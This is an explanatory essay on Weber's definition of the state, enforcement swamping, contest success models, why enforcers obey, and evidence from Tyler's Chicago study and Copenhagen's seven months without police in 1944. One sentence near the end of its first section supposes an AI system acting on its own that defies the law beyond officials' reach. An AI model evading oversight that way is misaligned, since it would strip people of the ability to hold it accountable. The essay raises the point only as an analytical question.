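# The state's monopoly on legitimate violence and the enforcement advantage it rests on

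## What does it mean to say that the state has a monopoly on legitimate violence?

The monopoly on legitimate violence is the state's successful claim to be the only source of the right to use physical force in its territory. Police may arrest a suspect and soldiers may fire on an invader because the law gives them that right. Everyone else may use force only as far as the law permits. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) made this claim the defining mark of the modern state, and scholars of politics still tend to start from his wording, even when they disagree with it.

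Weber gave the definition in a lecture to students in Munich on 28 January 1919. The First World War had ended the previous November in an armistice without a clear surrender, and a revolution had just brought down the monarchy. History Today's *World Wide Weber* describes Germany as split between nationalists who wanted to fight on and pacifists who wanted to stop. According to *Wissenschaft als Beruf, Politik als Beruf* (1992), Weber later revised and expanded the lecture for print, so the published text is not a transcript of what the students heard.

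### The definition, term by term

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defines the state as a human community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use ..." within a given territory.

Weber uses "human community" to mean only the people in it, and he sees the state as a relation in which some people dominate others. According to a review of *Max Weber's Theory of the Modern State* by the Weber scholar Andreas Anter, Anter insists that the state, for Weber, is neither an organism nor a thing with a substance of its own. So "the state claims" is shorthand for officials asserting something through laws, uniforms and court orders, and other people going along with it or not.

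Nobody becomes a state just by announcing that she alone may use force, as Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974. Jesse Spafford repeats the point in *A State-Tolerant Anarchism* (2023), which goes through twelve ways of defining a state. This is why Weber's definition in *Politik als Beruf* requires a state to claim the monopoly "successfully" (*mit Erfolg*, "with success").

Weber goes on to explain what makes the state's claim successful. Nowadays, he says, people grant other groups and individuals a right to use force only as far as the state allows it, and the state *gilt als* ("counts as") the sole source of that right. Success therefore consists largely in what people in the territory take for granted. A mugging does not refute the claim as long as the victim, the neighbours and usually the mugger know that the mugger had no right to use force.

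The state's "monopoly" is therefore on permitting the use of force. Weber contrasts the present with earlier periods, when clans, households and at times guilds normally used force without asking anyone's permission. He explains "legitimate" as "considered to be legitimate", so the word refers to what people believe.

"Physical force" and "violence" both translate one German word, *Gewaltsamkeit*, and are interchangeable here. The word "physical" matters more, because it distinguishes the state from organisations that pressure people by other means. Weber deliberately defines a church in parallel with the state, as an organisation that claims the monopoly of legitimate psychic coercion, which it applies by giving or withholding religious benefits. Economic pressure is not physical force either. A big bank may be able to push other banks into a cartel, but Weber does not call even this authority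 unless the bank can issue orders and expect the others to obey them as orders.

Weber stresses "territory" in his definition of the state. Unlike a club's rules, which apply to its members, a state's rules apply to everyone in its territory, including visitors who never agreed to them and people who became citizens at birth.

Weber defined the state again in *Economy and Society*, the opening part of which was translated into English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. There he calls a group "political" if its staff continually enforce its order within a territory by using or threatening physical force. A village community or a federation of guilds can meet that test. The group is a state if, in addition, membership is compulsory, the organisation runs continuously, and its administrative staff successfully uphold the claim to the monopoly of legitimate force when they enforce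 its order.

This version identifies who claims the monopoly. No ruler can enforce anything alone, so the claim depends on the obedience of officials. In the lecture, Weber explains their loyalty partly by belief in the ruler's right and partly by pay and social honour. He thinks the fear of losing pay and honour is the "final and decisive basis" of their solidarity with the ruler. He also stresses who owns the equipment. A feudal vassal paid for his own arms and provisions, so his lord had to rely on his personal loyalty, whereas a modern official owns neither the money he pays out nor the "war machines he controls". Anyone who wants to hold the monopoly must therefore keep it from their own officials as well as from outsiders.

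### Why Weber defines the state by its means

Weber defines the state by the means all states share, physical force, rather than by a purpose such as keeping people safe, doing justice or providing what markets don't. He argues that states and their predecessors have taken on practically every task at some time, from feeding the population to patronising the arts, but that they have not all accepted any one task, not even protecting personal security. He quotes Trotsky, who said at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks that every state rests on force, and agrees with him.

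Weber describes force as the state's last resort when other means have failed, not its normal or only means. But he also says that without force, the concept of a state would vanish. A tax office may send letters for years before anyone arrives at the door, but everyone involved knows that someone could.

A drawback of defining the state by its means is that a government that builds hospitals and a government that builds camps are equally states, and the definition gives no basis for ranking them. Weber intended this, and he chose terms that leave out present-day values because those values change.

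### Three grounds of legitimacy

Weber says that a state can exist only if the people under it obey the authority its rulers claim. He then gives three grounds on which they could accept that authority.

Tradition is the authority of the "eternal yesterday": people obey the patriarch or the prince because they always have. Charisma is devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet, a war leader or a great demagogue, whose followers obey because they believe in him. Legality is belief in the validity of rules and in the competence of whoever holds office under them. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* describes belief in legality as the most common basis of legitimacy today. People accept an order because it was made by the proper procedure, whether or not they like its content. They owe obedience to the office, and only within its powers.

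Real regimes mix the three types of legitimacy, and people also obey for reasons other than belief. Weber says in the same passage that "highly robust motives of fear and hope" determine obedience in practice, along with interests of every kind. People may fake loyalty for advantage, or submit because they are helpless and see no alternative. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* therefore treats legitimacy as the probability that, to a relevant degree, people will hold the appropriate attitudes and act on them. This definition leaves open how much obedience comes from belief and how much from fear, which has to be settled by evidence.

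Weber thinks rulers seek legitimacy because custom, personal advantage and affection are too unreliable to support a system of rule, even in combination. Every such system he knows of tries to cultivate a belief in its own legitimacy.

### What the phrase does not mean

Weber meant that people regard force as rightful only where the state permits or prescribes it, so private people can use force rightfully too. A householder who fights off an intruder and a licensed guard who throws out a thief both act with the state's permission, and a court can decide afterwards whether they stayed within it. This is delegated force, and it leaves the monopoly intact because the right to use it still comes from the state. Weber's own example is a father's right to discipline his children, a remnant of a household authority that sometimes included the power of life and death over children and slaves. Officials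 need permission as well, so a police officer has no more right than anyone else to beat up a neighbour over a hedge.

The word "legitimate" is harder to interpret. Philosophers often use it to mean a moral standing, such as a real power to put people under an obligation. Spafford points out that if the definition uses the word this way, philosophical anarchists, who deny that any government has such a standing, would have to conclude that there are no states. Weber's sense avoids this problem because it concerns whether subjects accept a regime's authority as rightful, and someone who thinks the regime monstrous can still correctly report that they do.

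The monopoly is also a matter of degree, since Weber calls an organisation a state "if and in so far as" its staff uphold the claim. In the lecture he says that rulers in every country on earth have stripped private holders of armed power with "varying success". A government that enforces its laws in the capital but only weakly in the mountains has a partial monopoly.

### Bodin and Hobbes

The French jurist Jean Bodin had already set out half of the idea, the "sole source of the right", as a legal doctrine in 1576. He did so in *Les Six livres de la République*, written while Catholics and Protestants were fighting across France. He defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth, and took as its chief mark the power to make law for everyone without anyone's consent. In his view, lords who held their own courts did so by the sovereign's grant.

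The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason for this monopoly in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that where no common power exists, people live in fear of one another and have little reason to trust promises, because nobody can punish those who break them. Each person therefore has reason to give up the right to use force at will, if others do the same, and to authorise a sovereign to keep the peace. Hobbes was justifying obedience, which Weber only describes. He also thought that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who means to kill him, so in his view the right to self-defence does not come from the state. He held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

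### Taylor's objection

If "monopoly" means that nobody but the state uses force, and "legitimate" means that everybody accepts the state's use of it, no state has ever met Weber's definition. Spafford cites an unpublished paper by Marshall Cohen, who observes that in every supposed state some people, such as gangs, use violence that the state has not authorised. Every society also contains at least a few people who deny that their government has any special right.

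In *Anarchy and community*, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1982, the political theorist Michael Taylor (2009) asks whether people could do without the state, which gave him reason to ask exactly what a state is. He concludes that Weber's monopoly on legitimate violence, once qualified, amounts to less than it suggests. Force is concentrated, though incompletely, in the hands of some people, who try to determine who else may use it and when.

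This damages Weber's definition less than it seems to, because what Taylor retains still includes the attempt to decide who else may use force. Officials, unlike robbers, claim a right to license or forbid everyone's use of force throughout a territory, and that claim can be exclusive even when the force is scattered. Taylor's wording leaves out the other half of Weber's idea, that most people treat the claim as valid. Where they do, an unlicensed killing is a crime even if nobody catches the killer.

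The reply does make the definition depend on belief, and Spafford objects to that too. If a group is a state only when enough of its subjects believe in its right, any figure for "enough" looks arbitrary. Weber can answer that he needs no figure, since "in so far as" allows for degrees. That answer implies that some countries are only partly states, which seems about right for a country where armed groups hold whole provinces.

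### Right, strength and the enforcement advantage

Much of the confusion over Weber's phrase comes from running together three conditions that can come apart.

A *monopoly of right*, the kind Weber defined, exists where people treat the state as the only body that can make force lawful.

A state would have a *monopoly of strength* if it were so powerful that nobody in its territory could use force without its permission. Cohen's example of gangs is enough to show that no state has one.

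The *enforcement advantage* is the state's ability to find and overpower any particular person or group that defies it, without unsustainable expense or losses. It requires much less than a monopoly of strength. Where many people own guns, citizens together may be far better armed than the police, but the police can still arrest the members of any one household. Many burglars go free because catching them isn't worth the effort, even though the state could catch them.

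Nozick's account of the state comes close to this third condition. As Spafford quotes it, a state must announce that it will punish everyone it discovers to have used force without its permission, so far as its abilities, the costs and its other business allow. Spafford changes the requirement from announcing this to trying to do it, but notes that a lone woman who breaks up fights whenever she safely can is also trying to stop unauthorised violence, and would stop all of it if she could. She differs from a government only in how much she is able to do. Spafford therefore rejects the definition. The example also suggests that ability, which the word "monopoly" tends to obscure, deserves separate attention.

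Rulers can have the strength to govern without being regarded as legitimate. Weber describes rulers whose bodyguards share their interests so closely, and whose subjects are so helpless, that the rulers can stop even pretending to be legitimate. He adds that the guards still need some ground for obeying, so belief in the ruler's legitimacy persists within the inner circle. Strength can also produce legitimacy, since minorities have often imposed an order by force that the people who resisted it later came to regard as legitimate.

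It is harder to say whether a state could keep its monopoly on the right to use force after losing its enforcement advantage. Keeping that right doesn't require a monopoly of strength, since no existing state has one. But on Hobbes's view, the duty to obey lapses when the state can no longer protect its subjects. Weber gives more independent weight to people's belief in the state's legitimacy, which leaves room for that belief to last some time after the power behind it has gone, though his definition also requires the state to claim its monopoly "successfully". Suppose that a company, or an AI system acting on its own, could defy the law, and officials could neither find it nor stop it with the resources they had. Would people go on treating the state as the only source of the right to use force, and for how long?

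## How can a few enforcers rule a population that outnumbers them?

Law enforcers are a small minority almost everywhere, so the state could hardly keep its enforcement advantage if everyone resisted at once. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that nothing in human affairs is more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. Because force is "always on the side of the governed", he argued, rulers have only opinion to support them. He applied this to military despotisms as well as free governments.

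### Police, guns and people

EU countries had 1,537,588 police officers in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025). Wahl's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022* gives an average of 341 officers per 100,000 people for 2020–2022, or one for about every 290. If each officer works 40 of the week's 168 hours, only one is on duty for every 1,200 or so residents at any moment, counting those with desk jobs. In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated May 2026) reports about 770,000 sworn officers in 2024, roughly one for every 440 people.

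Civilians also own most of the world's guns. The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that in 2017 civilians held 857 million firearms, armies 133 million and police forces 23 million, or more than five civilian guns for every state-held one. The estimate is nine years old and rough. The Small Arms Survey warns that some countries' data are less complete than others', and that better reporting explains some of the changes since its 2006 count. An *NZ Herald* article on the same estimate puts 393 million of the civilian guns in the United States, about 500 for each American police officer.

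Counting guns overstates a population's strength against its government. Armies have tanks and aircraft, and soldiers and police officers train together and take orders, while most civilian guns are stored at home. But a government that had to fight a large fraction of its people on the same day would probably need far more officers than any police force has. An explanation of its rule must therefore show why so many people so rarely resist at once.

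### Enforcement swamping

Part of the explanation is that breaking the law is dangerous alone and much safer in a group.

Suppose 100 people live under a rule, and each of them gains 1 by breaking it. The fine is 5. The state notices every violation but has the staff to fine only 10 people a day. People decide whether to obey only by comparing the gain with the expected fine. If everyone else obeys, a person who breaks the rule is certain to pay 5 for a gain of 1, so she obeys too. If all 100 break it, the state can fine only one in ten, so the expected fine is 0.5, which is less than the gain.

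When more than 10 people offend, the expected fine is 5 × 10 divided by the number of offenders, so it equals the gain of 1 when 50 people offend.

| People breaking the rule | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Average result per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100% | 5 | −4 |
| 25 | 40% | 2 | −1 |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 12.5% | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The tipping point is 50 offenders. With fewer than that, offending loses money on average, so some offenders stop, which raises the risk for the rest, until nobody offends. With more than 50, the process runs in reverse until everyone offends. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The same 100 people, under the same law and officers, could therefore be orderly or lawless, depending on how many offended at first.

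Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, called this effect "enforcement swamping". *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) imagines 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in a car park meant for shoppers. One ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is only $3, less than the price of parking legally, so they carry on. If everyone parks legally, a lone offender is sure to get a ticket. He thought offenders find safety in numbers, as prey animals do, and that riots work the same way.

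Other models reach the same result in different ways. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) finds that several equilibria arise naturally when the state fixes its enforcement resources in advance and can't expand them later. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* treats crime as something that spreads through a population, and each of its models has a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium with a threshold between them. The paper notes that such abstract models yield no empirical findings.

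The real-world evidence is mixed. UNODC's *Criminal Justice System Response* (2023), a chapter of the UN crime office's global study on homicide, reports that police in the Americas had slightly more than 4 homicide suspects for every 10 victims in 2021, compared with 11 in Europe and 19 in Asia. Latin America and the Caribbean have about as many police per head as other regions but far more killings, so each officer has more cases. This is the pattern we would expect if police were swamped. UNODC suggests overstretched police as one cause of the low number of suspects, but also points out that gang killings are harder to solve than domestic ones and that organised crime corrupts the police.

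The American record fits the model less well. The Council on Criminal Justice calculates that the United States had 30.3 officers for every 1,000 serious crimes in 1980 and 107.0 in 2024. But clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police solve by an arrest or close in some other way) have stayed roughly level for three decades, and the rate for homicide was 65% in 1995 and 61% in 2024. Clearance rates should have risen a lot if a shortage of officers had been protecting offenders. Extra officers don't seem to help much when nobody knows who committed the crime.

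### How one punishment can deter everyone

A state stuck in the bad equilibrium can try to punish more people. In the example with 100 people, it would need to be able to fine more than 20 a day. If it can fine only 10, it does so every day and changes nothing, but if it can fine 21, it soon has nobody left to fine. Kleiman's car park would need four ticket-writers, who would raise the expected fine from $3 to $12. Once 200 commuters stop breaking the rules, the risk of a ticket for the remaining 800 rises to 50%, and the authority can soon move the three extra ticket-writers elsewhere. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect and reduce the amount of punishment.

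Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) argue in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that when an illegal trade becomes more profitable, enforcement does more good before the market has grown than afterwards.

But the state can do much better without extra staff by announcing whom it will punish first. Suppose the 100 people are numbered from 1 to 100, and the state can now fine only one person a day. It announces that it will fine the offender with the lowest number.

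Person 1 knows that if she breaks the rule she will gain 1 and pay a fine of 5, whatever the others do, so she obeys. Person 2 can work out that person 1 will obey, so he would be the first to be fined if he broke the rule, and he obeys too. Person 3 reasons about the first two in the same way, and so on up to person 100. Nobody breaks the rule, so the state never has to collect a fine.

*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) gives a two-person example. Al and Bob each face a cost of $10 for complying and a penalty of $15 for violating, and the state can punish only one of them. If it picks at random, both violate, because the expected penalty is only $7.50. If it announces in advance that it will punish Al first, Al complies. Bob would then be the only one left to punish, so he complies too. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) shows in simulations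 that this kind of priority can tip a larger group into compliance.

This is the best answer anyone has to Hume's puzzle in terms of force alone, and it depends on some strong assumptions.

The first is detection. The example assumes that the state notices every violation, but the state doesn't need to notice them all. With a fine of 5 and a gain of 1, the first person on the list obeys as long as the state notices more than one violation in five. If it notices fewer, she breaks the rule, and so does everyone after her. Hiring more people to collect fines makes no difference, because the state doesn't know whom to fine.

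People also have to know the order in which the state will punish offenders and believe the state will follow it. Kleiman says the state could rank commuters by licence plate, as long as those at the top of the list can tell that they are. He is wary of bluffing, because a threat the state fails to carry out makes people doubt the next one.

The third assumption is that people calculate and expect each other to calculate. Person 100 obeys only because she is confident that the other 99 will. If person 7 is drunk or desperate and breaks the rule anyway, he uses up the only fine, and persons 8 to 100 can break it without being fined that day. A state with a capacity of 10 could fine up to nine reckless people and still deter everyone else. So a real state needs enough capacity to punish the people it can't deter, plus a little more.

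Finally, offenders must not make a pact. If all 100 agree to break the rule, they gain 100 in total and pay a single fine of 5. The other 99 could reimburse person 1 by paying about 0.05 each. Even against a capacity of 10 fines, they would gain 100 and lose 50. Kleiman admits that his commuters could swamp the ticket-writer on any day they agreed to, but replies that offenders rarely hold meetings. This seems right for commuters and most burglars, but trade unions and guerrilla armies meet often. A pact also needs trust, since person 1 must believe that the others will pay her back and won't inform on her. This gives a government good reason to go after organisers before ordinary offenders.

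### Certainty and severity

If people were perfectly calculating, a state that caught few offenders could make up for it with harsher penalties, because a 10% chance of a fine of 50 costs as much on average as a guaranteed fine of 5.

Criminologists mostly find that harsher punishment doesn't make up for a low chance of being caught. In a 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He also stressed that a visible police presence deters crime before there is anyone to arrest.

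Kleiman attributes the difference to how people make decisions. Many offenders are impulsive and badly informed. They give too little weight to the distant future and, like most people, underrate small risks of disaster. He thought the American system was almost designed to fail with them, because it left most offences unpunished and gave a few offenders very long sentences, almost at random and long after the crime. American prisons and jails held about 300,000 people in the mid-1970s and more than two million by 2005. Crime had fallen from its peak by then, but was still about twice as common as in the 1950s and early 1960s.

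People can only respond to the risk they think they face. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes a model in which perceived risk drives behaviour, and punishment matters because it changes people's estimates of what will happen next time. The same point appears in work on poaching and illegal fishing. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* describes deterrence as depending on the authorities' ability to detect and punish offenders, or at least on offenders' belief that they will. It adds that violations are hard to detect, offenders are good at evading wardens, and wardens are often underfunded.

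Some police forces have tried to put the announced threat into practice. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, describes programmes in which officials explicitly warn their targets, and treats the warning as a form of advertising. Kleiman thought two American programmes showed the idea could work: a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, and HOPE, a probation scheme in Hawaii with swift, predictable sanctions. But Pamela Lattimore and colleagues tested the HOPE model at four sites in other states and reported in 2016 that it didn't clearly reduce rearrests compared with ordinary probation. The finding that certainty of punishment matters more than severity looks fairly solid, but the evidence on how much an announced threat can achieve is weaker.

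Harsh punishment is therefore a poor substitute for information. If a government rarely finds out who broke its rules, even brutal punishments can leave most people thinking, correctly, that they will get away with breaking them.

### Why the enforcers obey

The argument so far assumes that officers carry out the punishments. Hume saw that their obedience most needs explaining. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

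Hume distinguishes several kinds of opinion that support a government. The first is that government is useful and that no other government that could easily replace the present one would be better. The second is that the rulers have a right to power, which people believe largely, he thinks, because they become attached to governments that have lasted a long time. A third concerns the right to property. Self-interest, fear and affection also make people obey, but Hume calls them secondary because they work only on people who already expect the ruler to have authority. Nobody hopes for a reward from a man who has no power to give one, and a tyrant alone can physically threaten only the people near him. Any further power he has, Hume says, must rest on our own opinion or "on the presumed opinion of others".

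The last phrase can explain obedience even where nobody thinks the ruler has any right to rule. A palace guard of 100 soldiers might all despise the dictator, who has announced that the first soldier to refuse an order will be shot. Each soldier expects the other 99 to carry out that threat, so each obeys, and their obedience makes the threat credible. The dictator supplies no physical force himself. The arrangement lasts as long as the soldiers expect it to, and it can end within hours if enough of them learn what the others think.

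The economist Kaushik Basu has built a general theory of law on this idea, most fully in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). He argues that a new law can change what people expect of one another, though not what they are physically able to do. A driver slows down because he expects a police officer to stop him. The officer stops speeding drivers partly because she expects trouble from her superior if she doesn't, and the superior expects trouble from someone else. The chain eventually leads back to people already in it. On this account, a law works by steering everyone towards one of several possible self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, and a law that nobody expects others to follow has no effect.

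Basu's theory explains well why a pattern of obedience holds once people expect it, but less clearly why they come to expect obedience to this ruler rather than to a rival whose orders look equally official. Legitimacy may fill that gap. If most soldiers believe that the president won the election, each soldier, even one who voted for someone else, has a reason to expect the others to follow the president. Belief in a ruler's right to rule would then support force by helping enforcers predict whom the others will obey. How much ordinary people's obedience depends on such belief is a separate question that requires field evidence.

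The political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), treats the policing of rights against officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a ruler abuses two groups of citizens, and each group loses 3 from the abuse. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If both do, each loses 1. If neither does, each loses 3. A group that resists alone loses 4, because it suffers the abuse as well as the loss from resisting. So each group wants to resist only if it expects the other to, and the ruler can survive even though both groups would be better off acting together.

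A ruler can make joint resistance even harder by abusing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. Weingast argues that citizens have difficulty overcoming such asymmetries without some central coordination. In his account, democracy is stable when it is in officials' own interest to respect its limits. A constitution can help by giving everyone the same idea of what counts as a violation, so that each group can expect the other to react to one.

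All of these accounts assume that enforcers are people with expectations and opinions, so weapons that could do the work of soldiers would matter a great deal.

### What happens when someone fights back

Most people who get a visit from the police don't try to defeat them by force. Americans privately own hundreds of millions of guns, yet assailants kill between 25 and 80 officers a year, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. Assaults on officers are much more common, with about 86,000 in 2024, but even people who punch an officer rarely expect to stay free by fighting.

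Economists who study conflict describe such fights with a contest success function, a formula that turns the relative strength of two sides into each side's chance of winning. The best-known version goes back to Gordon Tullock. If the state brings force F and the resister brings force R, the state wins with probability

F^m / (F^m + R^m)

where m measures how decisive superior strength is. If m is 0, strength makes no difference and every fight is a coin toss. The higher m is, the more reliably the stronger side wins.

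| Strength of state against resister | State wins if m = 1 | State wins if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 5 to 1 | 83% | 96% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 20% |

A resister who is much weaker than the state gains little at first by growing stronger. With m = 2, doubling her strength from a tenth of the state's to a fifth lowers the state's chance of winning by only three percentage points. Doubling it from half the state's strength to parity lowers that chance by 30 points, and doubling it again lowers it by another 30. A state that watches only how often it wins could therefore notice a serious rival rather late.

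The formula also shows why the total strength of the population matters little from day to day. Suppose 100 officers police 1,000 residents, and everyone is equally well armed. If all the residents fought at once, the state would win 9% of the time with m = 1 and 1% with m = 2. But if one resident refuses to pay a fine and the state sends ten officers to her door, the state wins 91% of the time with m = 1 and 99% with m = 2.

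An occasional loss isn't a disaster for the state either, because it can come back and has to win only once. With m = 1 and ten officers at the door each time, a resister has about one chance in 1,300 of holding out three times in a row, assuming she doesn't get stronger between visits and the state can bear its losses.

How much stronger the state needs to be depends on how much the resister has to gain. Someone who would gain 1 by winning and lose 5 by losing should not resist if the state wins more than one fight in six, which it could do even if it were the weaker side. If the gain is 20 and the loss is still 5, the state has to win more than 80% of fights to deter resistance, which takes a strength advantage of more than 4 to 1 if m = 1 and more than 2 to 1 if m = 2. A state that easily deters tax cheats could therefore still fail to deter someone who stands to gain a province.

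The formula is a convenient assumption, and nobody can look up the value of m for a given conflict. It also treats 10 against 1 as the same contest as 10,000 against 1,000, which is doubtful. Most importantly, it covers only fights that take place, so it leaves out resisters the police can't find.

### What "overwhelming" has to mean

A state's force can be overwhelming even if it doesn't exceed everyone else's combined. The state needs local superiority (more force than each challenger at the place and time of the challenge), reliable detection, and enforcers who obey.

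The chance that the state punishes a person who defies it is roughly the chance that it finds her, times the chance that officers act on the order, times the chance that they win. Suppose a state finds one offender in ten, and its officers always obey and outnumber each offender 10 to 1. With m = 2, it punishes 9.9% of offenders. Sending a hundred officers for each offender instead of ten raises that to 10.0%. If the state still sends ten but finds one offender in five, it punishes 19.8%. Once a state has clear local superiority, better information can therefore increase punishment far more than additional force can.

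When detection or strength fails, it usually fails in one case, and the state can try again in the next. Loyalty can fail across the whole force at once, because officers' obedience depends on whether they expect other officers to obey, and the state may then have nobody left to send.

A challenger could therefore overcome the enforcement advantage without matching the state's total strength. It could stay hidden, or be strong enough in one place that the state can't bear the losses needed to beat it there. It could also persuade the state's officers that their colleagues are about to stop obeying.

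## Do people obey because of force or because they accept the state's authority?

The commuters in Kleiman's car park decide whether to obey by comparing the gain from disobeying with the expected fine. Most people never make such a comparison before deciding not to burgle the house next door, and it isn't obvious that fear of punishment affects their decision.

One view is that people obey mainly because they expect the punishment for disobeying to outweigh the gain, so many would break the law if there were no police. The other is that people obey mainly because they think the law is right or that officials are entitled to make it, so the police are needed only for a stubborn few. The two views make different predictions about what happens when enforcement disappears, and about whether people's opinion of the authorities affects their behaviour when the risk of punishment stays the same.

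People may accept a law because they agree with what it requires or because they accept the state's right to make it. Only the second kind of acceptance is legitimacy in Weber's sense. A woman who doesn't kill her neighbour because she thinks killing is wrong would behave the same way without a state, so her restraint doesn't show that she accepts its authority. If she also waits at a red light on an empty road with no camera in sight, she may well be deferring to somebody's right to make the rule.

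### The Chicago study

The best-known evidence for acceptance comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in spring 1984 and reinterviewed 804 of them a year later. The interviewers asked residents how often they had committed six everyday offences (speeding, parking illegally, littering, making too much noise, driving drunk and shoplifting), how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether they thought the acts were wrong, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts.

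*Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book by the sociologist Hamilton (1991), reports that people's decisions to comply depended mainly on their own moral standards and their sense that the authorities' demands were legitimate. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because officials can do more to change it. He found that it depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts followed fair procedures. That judgment depended on things like whether they had a chance to give their side of the story. The outcome of the case mattered less.

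Hamilton found the argument powerful but warned that several causal models might fit the data equally well. The results from tracking people over time are the most useful for working out causes, but they rest on the smallest samples. Only 291 people in the second round had recently had dealings with the police or courts in which they had something at stake. Hamilton suspected that the findings might hold only in stable, fairly prosperous democracies, since revolutionaries usually complain about who gets what and seldom about procedure. She thought a government could not "buy time" by letting people speak freely about food if they had too little of it.

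Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, partly answered that doubt with surveys from a wide range of African countries. They found that people who thought their government trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. But the surveys still measure only what people tell interviewers.

### Can a survey tell belief from fear?

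Someone who tells a telephone interviewer that everyone should obey the police may believe it, may be wary of the interviewer, or may have talked himself into approving of something he can't change. Even if he is sincere, his belief may not be what makes him obey. Police who treat people fairly may also be better at catching offenders, in which case respect for them and fear of them would rise together. According to *Identifying legitimacy* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2022), the central difficulty is that whatever changes people's own wish to comply usually changes their material incentives too.

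Interviewing the same people twice shows which attitudes changed before behaviour did, but something else could still have changed both. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that nobody had yet established that fair policing causes people to obey the law more.

Researchers can separate the two motives more cleanly in a laboratory. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) had participants play a public goods game. Each "citizen" decided how much money to put into a common pot that benefited everyone. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each citizen earned more by keeping her own money while the others contributed. Another participant, the "authority", could then pick one citizen to punish, and the other citizens could help or hinder the authority. They had much less to fear from the authority by then,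 so their choice is a reasonable measure of whether they thought it deserved support.

Participants were more willing to help an authority who received a fixed salary than one who kept the penalties, but only when they could see clearly what the authority was doing. This fits Weber's description of the modern official, who doesn't own the money he collects.

So legitimacy can affect behaviour even without fear. The experiment can't show how large the effect is outside the laboratory, where the stakes are higher and people have to obey an authority as well as assist it.

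### What happened when the police disappeared

The opposite test is to remove the force without changing people's beliefs. No government would do this on purpose, but it has happened a few times by accident.

On 19 September 1944, the German forces occupying Denmark dissolved the Danish police. They deported about 2,000 officers, and the rest, three or four times as many, went into hiding or stopped police work. Trolle (1945), who ran the Copenhagen prosecutor's office, describes the following months in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"). Courts and prisons stayed open, but almost nobody investigated crimes. In late October the city set up an unarmed watch, at first with only about 30 men on duty at a time for a city of around a million. It grew to about 1,000 men, but they could do little except arrest people they caught in the act.

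Theft increased at once. Insurers told Trolle that daily claims rose to three times the 1943 level, then settled at about double within a month. The thefts also got bigger. Victims reported about 100 robberies in November 1944, compared with 116 in all of 1943.

The Norwegian criminal lawyer Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, put the rise in thefts reported to insurers at tenfold or more. This looks inconsistent with the insurers' early figures, but it fits the value of the claims better than their number. Losses rose from the usual 35–50% of premiums to between three and six times premiums, a 6- to 17-fold increase.

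The courts gave the few offenders they convicted much harsher sentences than usual, but Trolle found, as Nagin did in a review decades later, that harsh sentences did little to make up for a low chance of being caught.

The police had not been especially good at catching thieves before this. In 1943 they solved about 7,000 of 40,000 reported thefts, a little over one in six. But if each theft had the same independent chance of being solved, a thief who stole ten times had only about a 15% chance of getting away with all of them. Without detectives, he could keep stealing until someone caught him in the act.

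Andenaes reports that embezzlement and fraud, where the culprit is usually known once the crime is discovered, don't seem to have increased notably. Members of the public stopped people from breaking traffic rules. Trolle heard rumours of many attacks on women. Hospital admissions for rape stayed very low, but they would miss most such crimes, and he knew of no better count.

The comparison has serious problems. Robberies had already risen from 10 in 1939 to 116 in 1943, while the police were still in place, so the war probably caused some of the later increase. Resistance groups stole cars, petrol and typewriters, and sometimes money, while ordinary robbers claimed to belong to the resistance. German soldiers still patrolled the streets. The sudden jump in thefts in the days after 19 September is therefore better evidence than the total for the whole period.

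The rise also involved very few people. Even if victims reported only one robbery in five, and a different person committed each one, more than 99.9% of Copenhagen's residents robbed nobody that November. Trolle was struck by how quickly people got used to the situation and went on visiting friends in the evening. Andenaes also shows how a large rise in crime can involve few people. In his imaginary city of a million men, abolishing the law against rape raises the number of rapes from 100 a year to 1,000. This is a catastrophe, even though at least 999,000 men still don't rape anyone and the law makes little difference to how most men behave.

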